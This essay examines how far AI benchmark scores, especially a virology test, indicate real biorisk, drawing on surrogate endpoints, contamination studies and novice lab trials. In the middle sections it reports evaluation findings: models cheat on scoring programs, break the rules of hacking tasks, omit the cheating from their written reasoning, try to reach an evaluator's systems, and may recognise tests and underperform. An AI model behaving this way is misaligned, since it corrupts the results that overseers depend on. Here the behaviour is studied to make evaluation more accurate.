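Medical researchers have long faced this problem. Trials that wait for patients to die or fall ill are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease. A drug that improves the surrogate is supposed to improve the outcome too.

Some antiarrhythmic drugs suppressed abnormal heart rhythms, which were associated with cardiac deaths, but patients taking them died at a higher rate than patients on placebo. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took heart attack survivors whose abnormal rhythms the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Deaths from arrhythmia, which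 the drugs were meant to prevent, were also higher, at 43 compared with 16.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcomes themselves worse. The association among patients was real, but it didn't show what would happen when a drug changed the heartbeat.

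For AI, the link between score and risk is more likely to weaken than to reverse completely. Training a model on test questions wouldn't normally make an epidemic less likely. For the link to reverse, something else would have to lower the risk, for example if a developer that worked on virology scores also introduced much stricter safeguards.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can stand in for the true outcome. Once researchers know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should give no further information about the rate of the true outcome. Applied to a test score, with the route being the way a model came to reach it, the criterion becomes:

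P(H|S, route) = P(H|S)

The worked example fails this test, since the left side is 0.46% for narrow training and the right side is 1.5%.

A surrogate can meet the criterion for some treatments and not for others. In Prentice's examples, blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking history could work in a trial of education programmes to prevent lung cancer, but not in a trial of preventive pills, because the pills don't work by reducing smoking. Similarly, the VCT's validity as a measure of risk depends on how the models improved. It can be a fair guide to risk among models that improved broadly, but a poor one among models that trained on virology questions.

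Prentice was rather pessimistic about finding surrogates that meet the criterion, and later work has mostly agreed. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Users of a risk estimate also don't need exact equality. Experts disagree so widely about epidemic risk that they could safely ignore a route that moved the estimate from 1.5% to 1.4%, but a fall to 0.46% might change what a government does.

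Where outcomes are common, people can check directly whether test scores predict them. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) considers when a company can release a change to an AI product based on test results alone, without first trying it on users. Schultzberg argues that the company needs a record of past changes showing that gains on the test predicted gains for users, and that the new change must be the same kind as the past ones. Agreement between the test and human judges isn't enough. When Schultzberg applied the method to 183 past experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, the link between test results and user outcomes was so weak that the decision rule sent every change to a trial with users.

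Nobody can build such a record for epidemics, because there is no series of past models with known scores and known effects on epidemic risk. Analysts can check the link between score and ability, for instance with lab trials, but they have to rely on expert judgment for the link between ability and harm.

### When the original estimate survives

The 1.5% estimate still holds after we learn how the score was reached if the experts had that route in mind. For example, if they were all imagining a general-purpose model that got better at biology along with everything else, and that is what happened, P(C|S) doesn't change. If they were averaging over several routes, learning that the model took the expected one can still change the estimate a little. In the earlier example, experts who gave narrow training a 20% chance should raise their estimate from 1.5% to 1.76% once they can rule it out.

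The estimate also holds if the developer reaches the score in an unexpected way that makes no difference to C. For example, the experts may have expected a bigger model, but the developer might instead let a model search the literature or spend longer on each question. If users get the same search tool and thinking time, the model may be just as able to help them in the lab, and P(C|S) can stay at 50%. If the developer used an expensive setup that few people could afford, the ability may exist without being widely available, and the 2.8% should be reconsidered.

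How any one model reached the score matters less as more models reach it. C requires only that some available model has the ability by 2028, so evidence that o3 reached the score through narrow training would lower the estimate only slightly if a later model reached it through broad improvement.

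## Finding out how the score was reached

Two models can get the same score in ways that imply very different risks. In the worked example, learning that the model had been trained narrowly lowered the estimate from 1.5% to 0.46%, but the example's inputs were illustrative. To correct a real estimate, an analyst has to find out how the model got its score. Developers rarely publish enough about training to settle this, so most of the evidence comes from further tests, such as giving the model new questions or removing some of its tools.

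### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This applies to benchmarks because developers know that customers and researchers compare models by their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following Manheim and Garrabrant. Each fits some of the ways in which a model can reach a score:

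- Regressional: the score is an imperfect measure of ability, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone. A developer that tests twenty versions of a model and reports the best result probably overstates that version's ability. Counting the best of many attempts has a similar effect.
- Extremal: score and ability go together over the usual range but come apart at the extremes. After thousands of practice questions, a model may outscore every human expert and still lack skills that any human with a high score would have. Narrow training can do this, and so can shortcuts in the question format.
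- Causal: something raises the score without affecting the ability. If the answers to a test get into the training data, the score goes up but the model needn't be any better at the task.
- Adversarial: an agent with a different goal exploits the measure. A model that has learned to seek high scores may hunt for the scoring program's answers instead of doing the task.

Regressional errors are the easiest to handle, since ordinary Bayesian reasoning can correct for luck in the score. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because the relationship between score and ability can change suddenly.

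### Broad improvement

If a model reached the score by improving at everything, including virology, the chance that it has the dangerous ability given the score, P(C|S), stays the same or rises slightly, as in the worked example. The best check is whether the model also does well on other tests of the same ability, preferably ones with different authors and formats.

A model may be less useful than its score suggests, because automatic scoring covers only part of what people need. SWE-bench Verified, for example, checks a model's bug fix only by running a set of tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects used in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had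 written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR adjusted the AI results to allow for inconsistent reviewing. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

Some of those fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written. The models, the most recent of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems. Experts who already knew that test scores exaggerate usefulness will have allowed for this, so it isn't a reason to halve P(C|S). Only experts who took a score of 60% to mean that a model can do 60% of real work need to correct their estimates.

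### Narrow training

A developer can prepare a model for a test without using the test's questions, by training it on similar tasks or tuning it to the answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing". It lowers P(C|S), but by less when the practice is closer to real work. For example, a model trained on thousands of lab problems to do well on a virology test has probably learned some virology.

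Altering a benchmark's tasks can reveal whether a model was trained narrowly for them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared scores on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, with scores on versions of the same tasks that had small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, which could explain part of the drop. This is difficult to rule out without a model that certainly hasn't practised for DeepSWE. Both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, so most of their skill carried over.

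DeepSWE had itself served as a check on older benchmarks. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, an established coding test, and zero on DeepSWE. If the November results reflect practice, a new test can lose some of its value within six months.

Keeping the questions private stops a model from memorising them, but it doesn't stop a developer from training it on similar ones. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. Only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Saturation can also reflect real mastery, so the finding isn't evidence that privacy fails to protect against leaks. It does suggest that privacy alone won't keep a test useful for long. Expert-written tests tended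 to be less saturated than others of a similar age, and larger tests less saturated than small ones.

Publishing half of a test and hiding the rest has a similar weakness. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) shows what to look for. It trained a model, Olmo 3 Instruct, on exact copies or close paraphrases of half the questions in each of three benchmarks, then scored the model on both halves and on a related benchmark. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the related benchmark, the model has learned little beyond the style of the test. The related benchmark has to be a good match, though, and the ones used here weren't ideal. For example, a test of logic puzzles was compared with a set of science questions.

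Another approach is to give every model the same practice before testing it, which should shrink any advantage that came only from familiarity with the task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that this depends on having suitable practice material, which experts would have to write for a specialised field. For virology, that would be expensive and would mean training models on the knowledge that worries people.

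### Contamination

If the answers to a test are in a model's training data, its score on those questions is almost no evidence of ability, so P(C|S) should be whatever the other evidence supports. This probability needn't be close to zero, since a model can memorise a test and also be good at the task.

SWE-bench Verified is an example of a test with both contamination and faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because o3 hadn't consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that checked for details missing from the task description, so a correct fix could fail.

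Such flaws lower the score of a model that works only from the description, but a model that remembers the original fix can still pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the version of the software in which that parameter first appeared. A programmer who knew the software well might have remembered this too, so this doesn't prove that the model had memorised the benchmark.

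OpenAI found more direct evidence of contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI gives examples but no overall rate, so it's clear that contamination exists but much less clear how many points it adds. But with scores near 80% and so many of the remaining problems faulty, even a modest effect could account for much of the recent progress.

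OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a model that passes 80% of the tasks must be passing at least about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. Others require details that the instructions leave out, and passing many of those would be a warning sign.

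Contamination can also enter much earlier, when a developer first trains a model on large amounts of text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four models from this stage, called base models, by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, along with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an older coding test, including a spelling mistake in one of them.

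The study then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6% and went from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The recalculated score can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some leaked questions anyway, or overstate it, because only word-for-word matches count as leaks. The score is still useful for checking a conditional estimate, because the analyst can usually leave the estimate alone if the model meets the condition without credit for any leaked question.

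If the training data are secret and the model doesn't reproduce the test, evaluators can next try rewording the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that models were more sensitive to changes in wording on tests with more contamination. But as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes, changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can also shift scores sharply, so a drop after rewording may mean that the model's skill is fragile rather than that it memorised the answers. Fragile skill is also a reason to lower P(C|S), but by less than memorisation.

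A contamination check that finds nothing is only weak reassurance. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method was consistently reliable across types of contamination and stages of training. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a test has leaked into the training data, and a check detects 60% of leaks and never gives a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance of a leak is still about 9%.

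### Shortcuts in the question format

A model can sometimes pick the right answer without solving the problem. For example, the correct option in a multiple-choice question may be longer or more carefully worded than the others. Skill at spotting such cues doesn't help people with a real problem, because they don't supply a list of options. P(C|S) should therefore fall to the extent that the score depends on this skill.

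A simple check is to show the model the answer options without the question. If it still scores clearly above chance, it is using cues in the options or has seen the test before. Evaluators can also ask the same questions without options, but this isn't a complete solution, since Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed choices.

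### Cheating on the scoring program

Tests that let a model run code or use a computer give it more ways to get a score without doing the task. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In some tasks the model exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests or extract the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

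If a risk estimate were conditional on "a time horizon of 100 hours", that one scoring decision would have determined whether the condition was met. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. Using that other evidence is a sensible fallback when cheating has made the main test unreliable.

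Such attempts are common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with rules about what they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked broke the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, many of which may have failed. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing results and knows of no successful cheating in the scores it has reported.

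Newer models vary even more in how often they cheat. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed agents' average cheating rates on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The two Google models differ this much despite coming out within days of each other, so even the developer's name is a poor guide. An analyst needs the rate for the particular model, and ideally for the particular test, because agents cheat more in scenarios that make cheating easy.

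The main way to check how a model reached its score is to read the transcripts. Asking the model is unreliable, since AISI found that models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often leaves out the cheating too. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. A second AI model can read large numbers of transcripts, and *EvilGenie* (2025) found that this was highly effective at detecting clear-cut cheating on programming problems and that extra hidden tests added little. Evaluators can also test for cheating by setting tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes research in which some leading models cheated on most such tasks.

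Some wrong answers pass without cheating because the tests are too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced stricter tests for half of SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 AI-written fixes. The top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points.

Successful cheating normally lowers P(C|S), because the model hasn't shown the skill the test is meant to measure. Estimates about hacking are a partial exception. A setup error made one of AISI's tests impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. This attempt doesn't support the model's score, but it is some evidence that the model can attack computers.

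### Added tools and repeated attempts

If ordinary users also have web search and the other tools used in the test, those tools lower P(C|S) only if they gave the model something that wouldn't exist outside the test, such as a published answer. Running the test again without the tools shows how much they contributed.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published on the coding company Cursor's website, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Its score fell sharply when Cursor restricted internet access and hid each project's later history. This drop measures the problem better than the 63% does, because the model may have been able to work out some of the fixes it looked up.

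Other evaluators have found much smaller effects. NIST reports that models succeeded through this kind of cheating in at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. It also cites a Scale AI finding that performance fell by about 15% when models lost access to a website hosting the answers. These results come from different models, tests and levels of access, so an analyst can't apply a correction from one to another.

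Repeated attempts raise scores quickly if only the best one counts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The higher score still largely reflects real ability if answers are easy to check, as when a program either runs or crashes. In a virology lab, each wrong suggestion could waste weeks, so a score from a single attempt is much better evidence of real ability.

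### Applying the checks to the virology test

SecureBio's detailed account of how it wrote and reviewed the VCT's questions doesn't cover who is allowed to see them. At least 68 virologists contributed questions, and others have taken the test. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, all the leading developers have cited its tests in their model documentation or safety policies. Running the test on a company's model over the internet also sends the questions to that company's servers. Leaks are therefore possible even if nobody has posted the questions publicly.

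A leak is unlikely to explain the early results. SecureBio recruited some of the question writers at a virology conference in mid-2024, months after Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist. Unless SecureBio tested a later update with newer training data, that model can't have seen most of the questions. The answers weren't easy to find on the web either.

Scores have since risen gradually, from 33.6% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. A model that had memorised the official answers would probably score far higher, as ERNIE did with 100% on HumanEval. The scores are therefore stronger evidence against a leak of all the answers than against a leak of some of them.

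Models consistently give an answer different from the official one on a few questions, which makes those questions useful for detecting leaks. If a new model gave the official answer to nearly all of them, memorisation would be a likely explanation, as with the copied spelling mistake in HumanEval. SecureBio could also remove the images from questions that have them, to see whether models rely on cues in the text.

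Models also did well on related tests such as ProtocolQA, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every area AISI tested. By the time o3 matched the best team, models from three developers had outscored most individual virologists. A leak at one company wouldn't produce this pattern, but heavy training on biology questions in general might. These tests are mostly questions and answers, so such training could raise scores on all of them without making a model much better at guiding real lab work.

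Developers also have little reason to train for the VCT in particular, though they may want their models to be good at biology. Unlike a high score on a coding test, which attracts customers, a high VCT score can mean that a company has to add safeguards.

The VCT results are therefore probably due mostly to broad improvement and only slightly to contamination. On this evidence, how models reached the score is a poor reason to reduce the 1.5% estimate. Whether the skill carries over to the lab is a separate question that has to be judged from trials with people.

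### When a score is too low

A model can also have the dangerous ability but fail to reach the score. The condition then seems unmet, and people may keep using the baseline risk when they shouldn't.

A model can score low because it refuses to answer, as Claude Opus 4 did on SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens. Clumsy prompts, broken tools and tests that reject correct answers also lower scores. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found both refusals and tool faults in transcripts of safety tests, so transcripts are worth reading for low scores as well as high ones. Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers, try several prompts, and ask the developer for a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably to reduce refusals.

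A harder problem is that a model might recognise a test and behave differently because of it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. METR was mainly concerned that later models might learn to hide bad behaviour. It didn't report that this model had deliberately scored low, and the model's cheating would have raised its score. Still, once a model can tell that it's being tested, evaluators can't assume that it is doing its best. They can make tests look more like ordinary use, or train the model briefly on similar tasks, which may bring out an ability it wasn't showing.

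Refusals or holding back can change the estimate a lot. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and that 80% of models with it pass a test, as do 20% of models without it. A failed test normally lowers the chance that the model has the ability to about 6%. If refusals or holding back make half of the capable models that would have passed fail instead, the chance after a failed test is about 16%, only slightly below the original 20%.

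| Route | Sign | Check | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad improvement | Related tests rise together | Other tests of the same ability | Keep it, or raise it slightly |
| Narrow training | High score on one kind of test only | Altered tasks, related tests | Lower it, by less if the practice resembles real work |
| Contamination | Model recites questions or copies their mistakes | New or reworded questions, score without leaked items | Rely on the other evidence of ability |
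| Format shortcuts | Model does well without reading the question | Hide the question or image, remove the options | Lower it by however much the score depends on cues |
| Cheating | Model reaches for hidden answers or scoring code | Read transcripts, set impossible tasks | Lower it, though for hacking the cheating may itself show skill |
| Tools or many attempts | Score falls sharply without them | Remove tools, count one attempt | Keep it if users have the same help and can check answers |
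| Hidden ability | Refusals, tool faults, signs that the model recognises the test | Fewer restrictions, better prompts, brief training | Don't treat a low score as proof of safety |

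## Finding out whether the tested skill carries over to the real task

Even if the models' virology scores are genuine, they come from written questions, while the dangerous ability in the worked example was guiding a person through real lab work. A VCT score is evidence of that ability only if skill at written troubleshooting carries over to the lab.

The most direct test is to give a model to some people and not to others, then compare how they do. Early studies of this kind assessed only written plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed them and reported that two of the larger ones, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant benefit over using the internet alone. It also pointed out that nobody had tested how much access to better information helps with the later steps towards an attack.

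Two later studies used models from around mid-2025. AI made no significant difference to the main result in the study done in a real laboratory, but it more than tripled novices' accuracy in the other, which used computer-based biology tasks.

### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research nonprofit. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025.

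The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters switched off. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI. Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped lab. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

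The trial had five tasks, and its main outcome was success at all three "core" ones: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues registered this outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, at least four of the nine completions would fall in the AI group about 76% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

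| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The P value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% compared with 63%) and the P value was 0.025. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, and four independent tests have up to a 19% chance of producing at least one P value below 0.05 by luck.

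Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

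People with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the fourth, so an early lead carries over to later steps. A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

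### What nine completions can rule out

With only nine completions in total, one or two people can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and surveyed forecasters had also predicted a clear benefit from AI. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

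Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to make no difference. A non-significant result would turn up 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it made no difference, so their probability of a doubling should fall from 50% to about 40%. If they had instead thought a tripling and no difference equally likely, their probability of a tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%. The AI group did slightly worse than the other group, which lowers both figures a bit further. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

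The result is more informative in absolute terms. By a rough calculation from the counts, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti's bioterrorism scenario assumed a gain of 10 points for a virus as complex as influenza. A gain that large falls outside the interval even though the trial used a simpler virus. So mid-2025 models probably couldn't provide the gain Righetti assumed, at least not to beginners with eight weeks of half-days.

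AI could raise the risk of an epidemic by more than any of these figures. The trial tested only one kind of user on one part of the process. It left out setting up a lab and getting materials, and AI might help more with those steps or with planning an attack.

### The computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The ten participants with no scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, each working sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on the longer coding and design tasks, mostly one each, either with or without AI.

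With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. This is roughly a 3.5-fold increase, far larger than any effect in the lab trial. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy rates.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI. The novices with AI were ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and they outscored expert virologists without AI, who averaged 22.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices may have had longer. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other benchmarks that had an expert score.

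Models alone often outscored the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most participants tried to check the answers, but about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, so they may sometimes have picked the wrong one.

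Novices with AI beat every model working alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. That result is doubtful because a few participants found the questions posted online.

### How both results can be true

Both studies included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models are unlikely to explain much of the difference in results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That probably explains part of the difference, but the people without AI also had different resources to rely on in each study.

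People with only the internet were bound to do badly on the VCT, because SecureBio had dropped any question that a web search could answer. Almost any useful help would look large next to their score of 5%. The lab trial didn't filter its tasks this way. They are common tasks with plenty of teaching material online, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Part of the computer-based study fits this explanation. In one long virology task, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and the AI group scored slightly lower than the others (53% compared with 58%). However, participants accidentally missed part of their instructions, which may have affected the scores.

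In a benchmark question, an expert has also already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them in the right technical terms. A beginner in a lab may not know that a result is abnormal or which details to mention. Most VCT questions include an image, but 40% of the AI group in the lab trial never uploaded one.

The two studies also count success differently. A model can beat the experts on the VCT and still get most of the questions wrong, but in a lab project one bad decision can undo several good ones. Suppose a project depends on five decisions, and AI raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 60%. The chance of getting all five right more than doubles, from 3% to 8%, but a trial with 77 people in each group could easily miss that increase.

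### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Whether later models will help more depends on why the novices failed. A better model could make a big difference if they followed bad advice, but better text from a chatbot won't change much if they lacked manual skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and lab notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with a design step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right because the correct materials were among those they ordered. But many had also ordered wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that they used the wrong ones.

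By the new count, only 29 people had a workable design, and 12 of them completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, not the 21% from the original count. Bad advice at the computer had stopped many people before their manual skill mattered.

A better model could raise the success rate considerably by giving more people a correct design. If all 60 people who ordered materials had started with one, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who got the design right may also have been more careful in the lab. Those who completed the task would still have had to produce the virus, which only 18% managed.

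Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written prompts better. This is the best evidence so far that a repeat of the trial would find a larger effect. But the evidence is only about the quality of the advice, and novices would still have to ask for that advice and carry it out.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people put too much faith in manual skill as a safeguard. Tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down, covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They point to iGEM, an engineering biology competition that 7,500 students, some still in high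 school, take part in each year.

The trial partly supports this view. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves. But iGEM students generally work in teams with experienced supervisors, and most people in the trial, working alone, failed the harder tasks.

Diagnosing unusual failures, which Jia and colleagues place among the slower skills to learn, is close to what the VCT tests, and models are good at it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, suggested that people call this knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many separate facts in mind without years of experience, but a model can. If so, a patient novice could learn the easier skills by practice and get much of the harder judgment from a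 model, though eight weeks may be too short to see that happen.

### Evidence from other labs and later models

Nobody seems to have published a randomised lab trial of novices using 2026 models. The other studies are smaller, leave out novices, or take place partly or wholly on a computer.

The study closest to the Active Site trial is a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that used OpenAI's o1, an older model than o3. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten staff members with no lab experience a three-day task. Three of the five with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had completed it. Even if AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of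 the time.

An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like this should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads people instead of aiming for statistical significance. In an early version of the pilot, a model that could see and hear kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. That kind of problem would not be visible in an average success rate, and a later model might not have it.

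Results from the UK government's institute, AISI, are more worrying. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus than the internet alone, and it checked this in a real lab. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI's internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard lab tasks. The first result is about writing a plan, so it is closer to the computer-based study than to the Active Site trial. The second is hard to interpret without a comparison group, since some novices in the trial succeeded at hard tasks without AI.

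Other work has tested what models can contribute when a person or a machine does the physical work. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard lab method over several rounds of real experiments. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks that require software tools, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot followed to assemble DNA. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a lab robot and its instruments, while researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench.

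Robots could make a novice's lack of manual skill matter less, but an attacker would need to own one or get past the checks of a company that rents them out.

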